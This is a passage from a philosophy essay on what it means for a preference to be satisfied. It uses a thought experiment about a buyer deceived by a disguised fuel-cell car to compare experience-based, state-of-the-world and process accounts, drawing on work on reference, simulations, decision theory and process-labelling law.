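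In one variant, the deceived man learns the truth on his deathbed. If only experience counts, he should conclude that his life went very well until he was told, and that the person who told him did him more harm than his wife ever did. He would more naturally think that his life had never been as good as he supposed. A hedonist can explain the man's anger at his wife by saying that she wronged him without making him worse off. His conclusion about his own life is harder for a hedonist to dismiss, unless the man is confusing how well his life went for him with how admirable or successful it was.

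Weijers argues that the original comparison is unfair. Since the two lives feel the same, anyone who isn't completely certain that only experience matters should choose the honest life to be safe. Even someone 95 per cent sure of hedonism would choose it, so the choice doesn't show that they reject hedonism. He calls this the freebie problem. It is a good objection to drawing conclusions from what people would choose, but a weaker one if we ask them which life went better, because they don't have to hedge against being wrong when they give an opinion. Gal did give something up, since she paid slightly more for slightly less acceleration, but the differences were so small that someone nearly sure of hedonism might have made the same choice.

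Weijers also doubts that readers can imagine the two men's experiences as equal. With so much deception, the hugs would probably lack some tenderness, and readers may think less of a man who fails to notice. He suggests another case, in which the deception makes the deceived person happier. Jenny and Fred are atheists, and she loves talking with him about the arguments against religion. Fred secretly joins an obscure religion. He keeps up the conversations for her sake, and because his new faith celebrates marriage, he becomes a more attentive husband. Both die in a balloon accident before she can find out. Weijers compares her with a Jenny whose husband took up an online game instead, and whose marriage was honest but less happy.

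The deceived Jenny may well have had the better life. But Weijers gives her a better relationship as well as more happiness, and someone who rejects hedonism can count the relationship as good in itself. Deception can also be bad for a person and still be worth it, just as a broken finger is bad for you even if you would accept one in exchange for a long and happy marriage.

The commenter on *Gasoline Gal looks under the hood* who proposed the unfaithful husband excluded other harms, including any added risk of disease. The reader who said he wouldn't mind such an affair explained that he feels almost no jealousy. If so, he has no preference for faithfulness for the affair to frustrate, and we can learn little from his indifference about someone who has one. He also thought the illusion of faithfulness really is as good as the real thing, because a spouse who doesn't spy might never discover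 an affair, whereas Gal could open the hood at any time. But this difference shows only that the car's disguise is more likely to fail, and the experience account already includes that risk, because Gal would be upset if she found the fuel cell. It doesn't show that a disguise that lasts gives her what she wanted.

### Where the dislike of deception comes from

Silverstein accepts that people care about more than their experiences. He is writing about Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would supply a lifetime of pleasant illusions, but much of his argument also applies to the affair. He notes that "matters to you" can mean either that you care about something or that your well-being depends on it, and that critics of hedonism tend to conflate the two.

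To separate the two, Silverstein imagines a world in which tobacco companies have made cigarettes so addictive that almost everyone wants to smoke for its own sake. Smoking gives them no pleasure, and they neglect everything else. They get what they want, but it doesn't seem to do them any good. Heathwood would have to say that this world is impossible as described, because on his view anyone who wants to be smoking for its own sake, and knows that they are smoking, is by definition pleased. Silverstein anticipates this reply in a note and leaves it open. If his example works, it shows that fulfilling a desire doesn't always benefit the person, though the smokers still get the cigarettes they wanted.

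Silverstein then explains why people care about the truth, drawing on the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. When something regularly makes us happy, we come to want it for its own sake. Someone may take up philosophy because she enjoys it, and later want to continue even on days when it makes her miserable. In the same way, people repeatedly find that deception ends in suffering, so they come to want the truth for its own sake. They still want it even in the rare case where it would make them less happy. He concludes that our dislike of a deceived life is no evidence against hedonism, because happiness and unhappiness produced that dislike.

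The commenter's version of the affair removes the usual harms and leaves only the deception. If people still object to it, that doesn't favour either side. They would object if an undetected affair were bad in itself, but Silverstein's explanation also predicts that they would, just as someone once bitten by a dog may flinch at a dog she knows is muzzled. Their views on reflection are more informative. The person who flinches will readily admit that the muzzled dog is safe, whereas the commenter thought it completely reasonable to want a faithful husband even with the other harms removed.

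Silverstein also warns against trusting intuitions about circumstances very different from those in which we acquired them. This is more persuasive about a machine that simulates a whole life than about an affair, because some real affairs are presumably never discovered. Still, Weijers points out that we know only about the affairs that were discovered, and those tended to end badly. Our intuitions about how bad affairs are could therefore be wrong for hidden ones.

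Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't show that happiness is the only thing good for us. Silverstein thinks hedonism best explains why all our desires lead back to happiness. But the origin of a desire is weak evidence of what is worth having. Natural selection gave us many of our desires because they helped our ancestors have surviving offspring, and hardly anyone infers from this that offspring are the only thing good for us.

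Where a desire comes from doesn't determine what it is a desire for, either. In a note, Silverstein cites Brandt's observation that past happiness can shape what we want without being what we want. Gal's happiness in her father's repair shop may well explain her desire, but the desire is still for an engine.

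## The state-of-the-world account: a preference is satisfied when its content is true

If Gal's desire is for an engine, the obvious way to find out whether she has got what she wanted is to see whether the engine is there. On the state-of-the-world account, nothing else needs checking. Shaw (2020), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, sets out the usual version, which has two parts:

- A desire is a relation between a person *S* and a proposition *p*, which is something that can be true or false.
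- *S*'s desire that *p* is satisfied if and only if *p* is true. Otherwise it is frustrated.

Satisfaction in this sense means fulfilment, not a feeling of contentment. In *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, Farokhi Kakesh (2023) calls it "semantic satisfaction" and contrasts it with "agent satisfaction", which a blindfolded person gets from enjoying a fake chocolate cake they believe is real. Here, "satisfied" means the semantic kind unless the context shows otherwise.

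Whether this account supports Gal against Fuller depends on what Gal wants. Of the two contented owners of disguised cars, one wanted combustion and the other wanted only the roar, so only the second has got what he wanted. The account can accommodate people who want only an experience, because for them *p* is about the experience. It conflicts with the experience account only over people who want something else.

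So we can't use the account to judge whether a substitute is good enough until we know exactly what *p* is. That can be hard to establish, because people rarely state their preferences in full and don't always know them.

### What people leave out

Suppose Gal had asked only for a car with an internal combustion engine. Fuller could have bolted a small one into the trunk and left it idling while the fuel cell turned the wheels. He would have met her request as she worded it without giving her what she wanted.

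Delia Graff Fara raises this sort of case as a problem for the standard view in *Specifying Desires* (2013). Fiona truthfully says that she wants to catch a fish, but a tiny minnow wouldn't satisfy her because she wants a fish big enough to eat. If she catches a minnow, it is true that she wanted to catch a fish and that she caught one, but she hasn't got what she wanted.

Some philosophers don't share the intuition that the minnow fails to satisfy Fiona's desire. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, therefore argue from what people are disposed to do. Their character Millie is eating a cookie and says that she wants some milk, but the only milk in the refrigerator is spoiled, so she leaves it there. They reason as follows:

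1. If Millie had a desire that drinking any milk at all would satisfy, she would be disposed to do whatever she believed would get her a drink of milk.
2. She isn't disposed to drink the spoiled milk, although she believes that there is no other.
3. So she has no such desire, even though it is true that she wants to drink milk.

One objection is that Millie would like any milk but wants even more to avoid being sick. Grant and Phillips-Brown think their argument would work just as well with a weaker first premise, which holds only when other things are equal. The objection also seems to misdescribe Millie, who probably sees nothing attractive in a glass of sour milk. When a stronger desire outweighs a weaker one, people usually still see something attractive in the option they turn down. Someone who refuses a well-paid job because of the commute, for example, might regret having to refuse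 it.

David Braun has defended the standard view by distinguishing two desires. Farokhi Kakesh illustrates Braun's proposal with Jamie, who wants a Persian rug for his living room and receives one made to hang on a wall. According to Braun, this satisfies Jamie's desire to have a Persian rug but not his desire to have one for his living room. Farokhi Kakesh thinks that neither desire is satisfied, because when Jamie said "a Persian rug" he was speaking loosely about the kind he had in mind. *Underspecifying Desires* (2023) similarly argues that what we report someone as wanting may be necessary but not sufficient for satisfying one of their desires.

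These cases show that we can't infer *p* from what a person says alone, but they don't refute the definition if *p* is what the person actually wants. Fiona wants to catch a fish worth eating, and her desire is satisfied if and only if she does. Millie's case also suggests that we can find out what *p* is by offering people different versions of what they asked for and seeing which ones they accept. Singer did much the same with his friend's dinner. But on the state-of-the-world account, the friend's choices are evidence of what he wants, and he can want something that the experiment doesn't reveal.

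Other wants are too vague for any experiment to resolve. Fiona knew that a minnow wouldn't do. But suppose a driver who has never heard of fuel cells says he wants another car like his old one. There may be no fact about whether Fuller's car is similar enough. If someone explains the difference and he says he would rather have a combustion engine, he may be deciding then, not reporting what he wanted all along. Gal's deeper reasons may also be vague, since one reader pointed out that nobody had established that her motivations were well defined.

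When *p* is unsettled in this way, the account doesn't determine whether the substitute satisfies the preference. This seems right, because if a man hasn't yet settled what he wants, the seller has given him neither exactly what he wants nor the wrong thing.

### What the word "engine" refers to

A person can have a definite preference without being able to describe what they want. Gal might have a brother who also grew up loving the engines in their father's shop but never learned how they worked. He wants a car with "an engine" but couldn't explain how a combustion engine differs from a fuel cell. It isn't obvious whether Fuller's car has what he wants.

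Causal theories of reference suggest that satisfying a preference may not depend only on behaviour and experience. According to these theories, what a word refers to depends on what caused people to use it, which a speaker may know very little about. Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* that someone who has only heard that Feynman was a physicist can still refer to Feynman, because a chain of speakers connects their use of the name to him.

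Hilary Putnam (1973) argued for a similar view of words for kinds of stuff. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid people call "water" has a different and complicated chemical formula, which he abbreviated to XYZ. It fills the lakes and falls as rain, and nobody can distinguish it from water at normal temperatures and pressures. Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that "water" meant the same on both planets, and would correct themselves when they discovered the chemistry. Putnam then moved the story back to 1750, when nobody on either planet knew this chemistry. He thought that people on Earth were already talking about H₂O, and their twins about XYZ, though nothing in their minds revealed the difference. *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975) gives the argument at greater length.

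If this is right, then a man from Earth in 1750 who wants water and drinks XYZ hasn't got what he wanted, although nobody alive then could have told him so. But the example is less simple for desires than for words, because a thirsty man probably wants water only to quench his thirst. If XYZ does that too, it gives him what he ultimately wanted. The chemistry would matter to his ultimate aim only if he wanted water itself, as a pilgrim might want water from his own village spring.

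torekp, who wrote the story about Gal, applies the causal theory to desires. His reason is that desires explain actions by combining with beliefs. If you want to lose five pounds and believe that half an hour of daily exercise will achieve this, you are more likely to exercise. This works only if the desire and the belief are about the same thing, so he concludes that whatever determines what our beliefs are about should determine what our desires are for.

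His example is Allie, who receives anonymous gifts and love letters from Bob and falls in love with "my secret admirer". Her desire is for Bob because he caused it, even though she doesn't know who he is. By the same reasoning, the brother wants combustion engines because they caused his desire.

torekp later admitted that his argument was thin. When a reader complained that the post was "handwavey", he agreed, adding "or at least, link-wavey", because he had mostly provided links and a brief discussion. He wondered whether his stories did the job better than the theory. He had also told another reader that he was trying to slip premises past people before they saw where the argument was going. None of this shows that his proposal is false, but it does leave a difficulty that he didn't address.

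The brother's causal history alone doesn't determine which kind of machine he wants, because causes belong to many kinds at once. The machines he loved were combustion engines, but they were equally gasoline engines, noisy machines and machines that make cars go. Philosophers call this the qua problem ("qua" means "as"), because we need to know whether the machines caused his desire as combustion engines or as one of the other kinds.

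Even Putnam's claim that water's chemical structure makes it water is controversial. Lecture notes from the University of Washington mention the alternative intuition that XYZ is just another form of water. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that Putnam's verdict needs Kripke's view that substances have essences, from which Putnam later distanced himself. The case for hidden structure is weaker with machines, because we often classify them by what they do. People who learned the word "car" from gasoline cars usually accept that electric ones are cars. One reader of Gal's story wondered whether she could have claimed that Fuller's vehicle wasn't a car, but few people would have agreed with her. Her brother's word "engine" may likewise cover whatever makes a car go.

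The main rival to causal theories is the view that a word refers to whatever fits the description the speaker associates with it. If the brother thinks of an engine as the thing that roars and pushes the car along, Fuller's fuel cell and speaker may fit that description closely enough. But description theories needn't favour the substitute. Raatikainen, in *Theories of Reference*, notes that their defenders have answered Kripke with new sorts of description, including causal ones. The brother might associate "engine" with "the kind of machine that was in Dad's shop, whatever that was". A description theorist could then agree with torekp that he wants combustion. Raatikainen doubts that the two sides understand the question in the same way.

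For judging substitutes, it matters more whether the brother's desire leaves it to others to discover the thing's hidden nature. If he wants one of *those*, whatever they turn out to be, a mechanic can know better than he does whether he has got one, but if he wants something that roars, he can judge for himself. We don't need either theory of reference for Gal's own case, because she can describe combustion and has said that she wants it.

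Fuller also can't satisfy Gal's preference by redefining words. One reader asked whether a fuel cell might count as a form of internal combustion, in which case Fuller could have called it that without lying. Another replied that the conventional meaning of "internal combustion engine" excludes fuel cells. If the convention changed, Fuller's advertisement might become accurate, but Gal would still want the same machines as before and would have to ask for them in different words.

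In one sense, a deceived Gal gets what she wants. When she sees the disguised car and decides to buy it, she wants that very car, and she drives it home. But we can't tell from this why she wanted it. In Baumann's example, Chuck wants to drink some liquid that is in fact hemlock. He may be trying to kill himself, or he may just be thirsty. Gal wants the car in front of her because she wants a car with a combustion engine and thinks this is one. She gets the car, but her desire for one with a combustion engine remains unsatisfied.

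### Houses in a simulation

David Chalmers has argued that people who had always lived in a computer simulation would be right about most things. If so, they would also get much of what they wanted. Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, begins with a brain in a vat, which has no body and receives all its sensory inputs from a simulated world. It believes that it is walking in the sunshine when it is really in a dark laboratory, so most people conclude that it is massively deluded. Chalmers disagrees, at least if the brain has always been in the vat. His argument has five steps:

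1. Physics might rest on computation, with bits underneath the quarks and electrons. There would still be tables and chairs, just as there still were after physicists discovered quantum mechanics.
2. Beings outside space and time might have created the physical world. Many religious people believe something like this, and they don't conclude that tables are unreal.
3. Our minds might lie outside physical space and interact with it, roughly as Descartes thought. We would still have bodies.
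4. All of this could be true together, and the creators might have designed the computation to simulate a world. Most of our ordinary beliefs would still be true.
5. But this combination is equivalent to our having always lived in a simulation. So if we have always lived in one, most of our ordinary beliefs are true.

The argument is about beliefs, but it can be extended to desires because the same proposition can be the content of both. Suppose a woman who has spent her whole life in a simulation wants a house by the sea and gets one. If her belief that she has a house by the sea is true, then her desire to have one is satisfied. In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers treats virtual things as digital objects, which are real patterns in a computer. The woman learned the word "house" from digital houses, so a digital house is what she wanted.

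Suppose, by contrast, that a man grows up among brick houses and somebody secretly connects him to the simulation while he sleeps. Like the woman, he wants a house by the sea, and he soon seems to have one next door to hers. But he learned the word "house" from brick houses, and he doesn't have a brick house. Nautilus' *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers* quotes Chalmers on a similar possibility, in which simulators place him in a temporary copy of his world "to fool me". The two neighbours could have the same view and the same feelings about it, but only the woman has got what she wanted.

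On the causal theory, if the newcomer stays for forty years, his word "house" may gradually come to refer to digital houses, because they will have caused most of his talk about houses. Philosophers call this slow switching. Oddly, it would then be true that he had the house he wanted, although the house had not changed and he had noticed nothing. It would be more accurate to say that he had lost one desire and acquired another. The simulation would have satisfied the new desire, much as the waiter's soup satisfies a diner who has stopped wanting fish, but he would never have got the house he wanted when he arrived.

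Chalmers himself raises the objection that a simulation of a physical process isn't the process. A meteorologist's simulated storm, for example, doesn't make anyone wet. His argument suggests the reply that this is true only of storms in our sense of the word. If the woman has always lived in the simulation, what she calls "storms" have always been computational, and they drench what she calls "people". This reply assumes that her words refer to whatever has been causing her experiences.

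Some critics reject that assumption because they think we learn from experience itself what it is for something to be round or far away, whatever causes the experience. The woman would then want a house that is spacious in the sense we mean, and nothing in the computer is spacious in that sense. This is probably the most serious objection to applying Chalmers's argument to desires, because people seem to know what they mean by a spacious room without knowing what space is made of. But physics has already changed our idea of space a good deal, and people didn't conclude from relativity that their rooms weren't spacious. Chalmers can reply that learning we live in a simulation would be a stranger discovery of the same kind.

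In a talk at the Collège de France, Gaultier (2023) suggested that Chalmers's reasoning proves too much. Chalmers allows that people in a simulation might have a few false beliefs about the fundamental nature of things, such as that electrons aren't made of anything more basic. Gaultier argued that if their ordinary beliefs are true for the reasons Chalmers gives, their beliefs about fundamental reality are true as well. Suppose the woman wants her house to be made of matter all the way down, with no computation underneath. It seems clear that she doesn't get what she wants. If Gaultier is right, Chalmers's reasoning would imply that she does, which would be a good reason to doubt it. To avoid this result, Chalmers needs her word "house" to refer to something digital while "no computation underneath" keeps its usual meaning.

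Simulations can also be incomplete. Eric Schwitzgebel imagines one that contains only a single city, with false screens at the edge and fake news from everywhere else. Residents who travel beyond the edge cease to exist, then reappear with false memories of their trip. A woman in this city might want her sister in California to be happy, though neither the sister nor California exists. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) replies that such a world would be hard to keep small. If the woman talks to her sister on video calls and remembers the conversations in detail, something has to generate what the sister says. The obvious way is to simulate the sister, in which case the sister exists. This makes small simulations less likely but doesn't rule them out, and Chalmers says his main target was the idea that we could be wrong about almost everything. In a small enough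 simulation, even a lifelong inhabitant could fail to get much of what she wanted.

### The stranger on the train

The state-of-the-world account can make satisfaction seem too easy. Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has a disease that people believe is fatal, and coming to want very much that the stranger be cured. They never meet again. Years later the stranger is cured, but Parfit never hears about it. On the state-of-the-world account, the cure satisfies Parfit's desire, but it is hard to believe that it made his own life better.

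Parfit used this as an objection to the theory that a person is better off whenever one of their desires is satisfied. It is a serious objection to that theory, but not to the account of satisfaction. Parfit wanted the stranger to be cured, and the stranger was cured. Someone who denied that Parfit got what he wanted would have to say what else he had wanted. He may also have wanted to hear the good news, but that is a separate desire, and it went unsatisfied.

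We can therefore say that the desire was satisfied without saying that this was good for Parfit. The Success Theory excludes the stranger's cure from what is good for Parfit because the desire isn't about his own life, and the experience requirement excludes it because he never hears of it. Neither restriction changes whether the stranger was cured, so neither belongs in the definition of satisfaction.

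Desires that people have lost raise a similar problem, which Parfit also noticed. Some desires seem to be conditional on lasting until we can act on them. Shaw discusses Tom, who wants to eat, loses his appetite, and then eats anyway to avoid offending his host. According to the definition, the meal satisfies his earlier desire, and going to bed without eating would have frustrated it. Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley find both results plainly wrong. They propose that a desire can also be cancelled, so that it is neither satisfied nor frustrated, and that every desire has a second content, which is the condition it depends on.

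Shaw thinks we can keep the simpler definition if we separate two meanings of "satisfied". A desire can be satisfied because its content is true, or because it ends in the way desires of its kind normally do. An appetite normally ends when eating sets off the body's mechanisms for feeling full, so a pill that erased Tom's hunger wouldn't satisfy it in the second sense. If Tom's appetite has already gone, eating can't end it normally, which is why it sounds wrong to say that the meal satisfied it. But the content of his desire, that he eat, still came true. This is more convincing than adding a second content to every desire, because we already need the distinction to describe people with insatiable appetites, who are eating just as they want to but stay hungry.

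Normal endings improve Russell's theory of appetite because they exclude both the punch and the pill. But Shaw applies the idea mainly to appetites, and it is unclear what the normal ending would be for a desire like Gal's, since she might go on wanting a combustion engine for as long as she owns one. It is easier to say what would make the content of her desire true.

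## The process account: wanting a thing to come about in a certain way

Gal's desire is satisfied only if combustion moves the car, so it is partly about how the car produces its ride. According to the process account, many ordinary preferences are like this. A person has a process preference if she would rather get a result in one way than in another, even if both ways had exactly the same consequences. Someone who buys free-range eggs only because they taste better doesn't have a process preference, because a battery egg that tasted as good would suit her just as well.

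### Summits, prizes and shirts

A climber turns down a helicopter ride to the summit because he wants to climb the mountain. His preference is about how he gets to the top, since that is all that distinguishes him from a passenger once he is there. But the passenger also misses what climbing feels like, so the experience account could also explain why the ride wouldn't satisfy him. Suppose, then, that a guide secretly takes some of the climber's weight on the rope all the way up, and the climber thinks he feels light because his form is good. He reaches the top tired and proud, but he hasn't climbed the mountain in the way he wanted to.

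Whether someone won a trophy also depends on how they got it, because they could have been handed the same one. Games produce many preferences like this, and Bernard Suits explained why in *The Grasshopper* (1978). Every game has a goal that we can describe without mentioning the rules, such as getting a ball into a hole, and the rules forbid the easiest ways of reaching it. A golfer who carried the ball to the hole and dropped it in wouldn't be playing golf. If a chess player's opponent loses on purpose and hides it well, the player gets the trophy and the delight without having beaten anyone who was trying.

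A preference for the grandfather's watch over its twin is about history too, and so is a preference for goods made without forced labour. If a free worker and a forced labourer each sew a shirt from the same cloth to the same pattern, no examination of the shirts would show who made which. The climber cares about his own part in the result, the owner of the watch about a connection to someone he loved, and the buyer of the shirt about what happened to a stranger. Their reasons differ, but in each case a perfect copy of the result lacks something the person wanted.

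Gal cares about the present mechanism, as does someone who goes to a concert to hear a singer sing live rather than mime to a recording. It is easier to check whether preferences of this sort are satisfied, because a buyer can inspect the mechanism. Someone who cares about a thing's history has to rely on records and witnesses, which for most shoppers means the label.

### Sen's two kinds of outcome

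A standard model of choice describes each option by what the person ends up with. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1997) argued that preferences may also be sensitive to the process of choosing, including who chooses. He called the end result a "culmination outcome" and the end result together with the process that led to it a "comprehensive outcome". If *x* is the culmination outcome, we can write the comprehensive outcome as the pair (*x*, process).

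One of his examples is a guest at a garden party who spots the most comfortable chair. He would be delighted if the host led him to it, but he won't rush over and take it himself. If we look only at where he ends up sitting, he seems to want the chair and not to want it. With pairs, his ranking is straightforward:

(best chair, host's decision) > (ordinary chair, own decision) > (best chair, own decision).

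Sen was mainly interested in ways of choosing, but the same notation works for any process a person cares about, including how a fuel cell powers a car.

Suppose that Fuller's fuel-cell car costs $30,000, that a combustion car with exactly the same ride costs $31,000, and that Gal values every dollar equally. (The numbers are invented.) Let *v* be what the ride is worth to her in dollars. If she cares only about rides and money, the value of each purchase is:

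- fuel cell: *v* − 30,000
- combustion: *v* − 31,000

The fuel cell wins by $1,000, however much she likes the ride. Now suppose she cares about pairs, and that getting the ride from combustion is worth an extra *k* dollars to her:

- (ride, fuel cell): *v* − 30,000
- (ride, combustion): *v* + *k* − 31,000

She should choose combustion whenever *k* is more than 1,000. Someone who models her with the first pair of formulas will think she wasted $1,000, while someone who uses the second will think she spent it on something she wanted. Her purchase shows only that *k* is at least 1,000. Fuller could learn more about *k* by cutting his price until she accepted it.

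The formulas also give different results when she is deceived. Let *k* be 3,000, and suppose Fuller sells her the disguised car for $31,000 as the real thing. If only rides and money count, she is no worse off than if she had bought a genuine combustion car, because she has the same ride at the same price. If pairs count, the genuine car would have been worth *v* − 28,000 to her, and the disguised one is worth *v* − 31,000. That is worse than buying the fuel cell openly for $30,000, although she believes she got the best deal of the three. These figures measure how far she gets what she prefers, which may differ from how well off she is.

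### If an outcome can include anything

Gal's choice looked sensible once we added the process to the outcome. A sceptic may object that if we can add any detail we like, perhaps we can make any choice look sensible.

Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss this problem using another of Sen's examples. Someone who gets to pick first from three slices of cake takes the middle-sized one. When there are only the small and middle-sized slices, she takes the small one, because she never takes the largest slice, out of politeness. This violates a basic condition of consistent choice, that if you choose an option from a set, you should also choose it from any subset that contains it. If we describe the slices as "largest", "next-to-largest" and so on, the violation disappears, because the middle-sized slice is next-to-largest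 in the first choice and largest in the second.

But this works for everyone, polite or not, because we can attach to each outcome a list of the other options. Then no outcome appears in two different choices, so nobody can violate a rule that compares one choice with another. The psychologist Amos Tversky, whom Baccelli and Mongin quote, warned in 1975 that without some constraint "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

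In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome describes a man called Maurice who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, but would choose mountaineering over staying at home. These circular preferences violate transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Maurice explains that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering but not when it is Rome, so staying at home is a different outcome in each case. This may be a good defence, but if he can split an outcome in two whenever his preferences are circular, transitivity doesn't rule out anything.

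Broome replies that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If it is rational for Maurice to mind being a coward, staying at home counts as two different outcomes, and his preferences are consistent. Otherwise it counts as one outcome and his preferences are irrational.

Broome's principle requires us to ask whether a single preference is rational. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (Broome 1993) describes the view, named after David Hume, that no preference is irrational on its own but some combinations of preferences are. A Humean therefore has to say that each preference is rational on its own, which lets Maurice split outcomes as he pleases, and the theory is empty again. Many readers defended Gal by saying that preferences can't be irrational. If Broome is right, that defence would also prevent them from criticising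 anyone's choices as inconsistent.

*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) defends the Humean. It argues that decision theory assumes the description of a choice already includes everything relevant to the person, so the theory can't be used to judge whether that description is legitimate. That may be true of the theory, but anyone who wants to know whether Maurice is consistent still has to choose a description.

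James Dreier would instead distinguish two outcomes only if the person actually has a preference between them. He objects to Broome's principle because a motive that would make sense of someone's choices may not be the motive she has. For example, politeness would make sense of a guest's taking the small slice, but if she took it without looking, she wasn't being polite. Baccelli and Mongin think Dreier's principle is the best of those proposed, but point out that it can be hard to apply because people may not understand the distinctions a theorist wants to ask them about.

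Their more basic complaint is that these redescriptions save a rule only by making sure that it no longer applies. In response to their paper, Wolfgang Schwarz suggests keeping the simple rule of maximizing expected utility and constraining the utility function instead. This seems a good way to think about Gal, because the formula with *k* adds a single number that has to stay the same from one choice to the next.

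### Does Gal pass?

Maurice's preferences form a circle unless his options are described more finely. Gal's preferences don't form a circle, and her two cars differ physically whatever her tastes are and whatever else is for sale.

Her process preference also rules out some combinations of choices. Suppose she buys the combustion car at $31,000 over a fuel cell at $29,500. Then *k* is at least 1,500. If the next day, with the same tastes, she prefers a fuel cell at $30,000 to the same combustion car at $31,000, then *k* is at most 1,000. No value of *k* fits both choices. She would prefer the $30,000 fuel cell to combustion, combustion to the $29,500 fuel cell, and presumably the cheaper fuel cell to the more expensive one, a circle like Maurice's. Mentioning the engine doesn't remove the circle, so the emptiness objection fails against her.

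She passes Dreier's test as well, because she told Fuller what she cared about before he offered her any theory of it. Broome's test is harder. Baccelli and Mongin note that "rational" in his principle could mean two things. It might mean only that the preference coheres with the person's other attitudes, as Gal's does. Or it might mean that the preference itself is justifiable, in which case we need to know what reasons there are for wanting combustion.

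In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he doesn't care at all about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday, though nothing about Tuesdays could make sense of this preference. A buyer who insisted on a car built on a Tuesday, and could not say why, would have a similarly groundless preference.

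Gal can say that she grew up repairing these engines, understands what happens inside them, and enjoys being moved by a machine whose workings she admires. People who don't share her enthusiasm can still understand it. If these reasons aren't enough to justify a preference, then nobody can justify preferring a mechanical watch to a more accurate quartz one, or a sailing boat to a motor boat that arrives sooner. So her preference seems to pass, provided that Broome's principle is about whether a preference is reasonable to have, not whether everyone ought to have it. This assumes that she wants combustion for its own sake, which she wasn't sure about.

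### Essences, side effects and better desires

The reader who accused Gal of essentialism also mentioned a buyer who discovers that the autographed picture he bought on eBay is a forgery. But as with the watch, the buyer cares about a plain historical fact, which is whether a particular person signed the picture.

The charge does hold against some people. A man might think that a trace of his grandfather's courage has passed into the metal of the watch. If he would lose interest on learning that it hadn't, his preference rests on a mistake. We can test for this by correcting the belief and seeing whether the preference remains. How people actually respond to originals and copies is a question for experiments. Gal knows enough about engines to teach a lesson on them, so she would probably keep her preference after hearing one.

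Another suspicion is that people who claim to care about a process really care about its side effects. This is certainly true of some shoppers, who would refuse a shirt sewn by a forced labourer only because buying it would encourage more forced labour. Suppose the factory has closed, the workers are free, and a charity is selling the remaining shirts, so buying one rewards nobody who used forced labour. Shoppers who cared only about the effects of their purchase could now take the shirt. Someone who still doesn't want to wear it cares about how it was made, and neither preference seems confused.

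Fuller could run the same sort of test by offering Gal free repairs for life. If she accepted the fuel cell on those terms, the reader who thought she wanted a car she could fix herself would have been right.

Side effects may also count against her choice. *Gasoline Gal looks under the hood* drew a comment that gasoline sales benefit the Saudi royal family, whose values Gal is unlikely to share, so she may have been wrong to ignore this. That is a fair criticism of how she decided, and the calculation can easily include the side effect. If combustion is worth $3,000 to her in itself, but she would pay $2,500 to avoid supporting the royal family, its net value to her is only $500. This doesn't cover the extra $1,000, so she should buy the fuel cell. She would still have a process preference, but other things she cares about would outweigh it.

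Some readers went further and suggested that the preference itself could use adjustment, because it costs Gal money that she could spend on other things she values. Whether she should change depends on how much it costs. With *k* at 3,000 and no side effects to worry about, losing the preference would save her $1,000 but take away something she now values at $3,000, which is a bad bargain by her present standards. A reformed Gal would be glad of the $1,000, but that gives the present Gal little reason to become her. If combustion cars grew so rare that they cost $20,000 more, Gal would buy a fuel cell anyway, and it would be sensible to learn to love it, because that would spare her some regret without taking away anything she would otherwise have.

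Gal's preference does not wrong fuel cells, but some process preferences wrong people, and we have stronger reasons to give those up. In San Francisco in the 1870s, cigar makers used a white label to tell smokers that white workers, not Chinese workers, had rolled the cigars. A smoker who looked for that label had a preference about how the cigar was made, and if the label was accurate, the cigar satisfied it. But he ought not to have had that preference, because of what it expressed about the Chinese workers and what it did to their livelihoods.

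### May buyers care how a product was made?

Courts and regulators have argued about process preferences for decades. Kysar (2004), in *Preferences for Processes*, examines what lawyers call the process/product distinction, which separates information about a product, such as whether it could harm its user, from information about how it was made, such as whether production harmed workers, animals or the environment. Defenders think process information is presumptively a bad reason for regulators or consumers to treat two goods differently, at least if the process leaves no physical trace in the finished good.

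The distinction has come up in three areas of law:

- **Trade.** In the early 1990s, panels under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) ruled against American bans on tuna from countries whose fishing methods killed too many dolphins. The tuna in the can was the same either way. The GATT's members never adopted the panels' reports. The legal scholars Howse and Regan complain that the distinction became conventional wisdom regardless, and they doubted that it would go unchallenged for long.
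- **Food.** American regulators treated genetically modified foods as "substantially equivalent" to conventional ones and did not require special labels. Congress passed a disclosure law in 2016, but the Department of Agriculture's rules then exempted refined foods in which tests couldn't detect any modified genetic material. Those rules disappointed shoppers who cared about the process itself.
- **Speech.** Vermont required labels on milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone. In 1996 a federal appeals court blocked the law, holding that consumers' curiosity was not a strong enough reason to force dairies to speak.

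Defenders of the distinction worry that a government can use a label to frighten people about a harmless product, or to protect its own farmers from foreign competition. They also point out that forcing a company to publish facts about itself restricts its freedom of speech. Kysar replies that the distinction is too crude to deal with these problems, because people have many reasons for caring about processes. He considers instrumental, expressive and ethical accounts of preferences about processes, and he thinks lawmakers should accommodate such preferences instead of presuming they are ill-informed.

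He also gives a reason not to base regulation on the preferences consumers reveal through their purchases, as some advocates of cost-benefit analysis want to do. People can't act on a preference about a process unless they know about the process, and what they know depends partly on the disclosure rules. If the state doesn't require labels, shoppers can't tell treated milk from untreated, just as Gal can't check under a hood that is welded shut. They will buy both, and an economist might conclude that they don't care about the difference. Using that conclusion to justify having no labels would be circular.

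The worries about fear, protectionism and speech concern what governments should do about process preferences. They don't show that the preferences are confused, or that a substitute satisfies them. A shopper who wanted milk from untreated cows and unknowingly bought milk from treated cows did not get the milk she wanted, even if the appeals court was right that Vermont couldn't compel the dairies to label their milk.

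## Would people plug in? The experience machine and its tests

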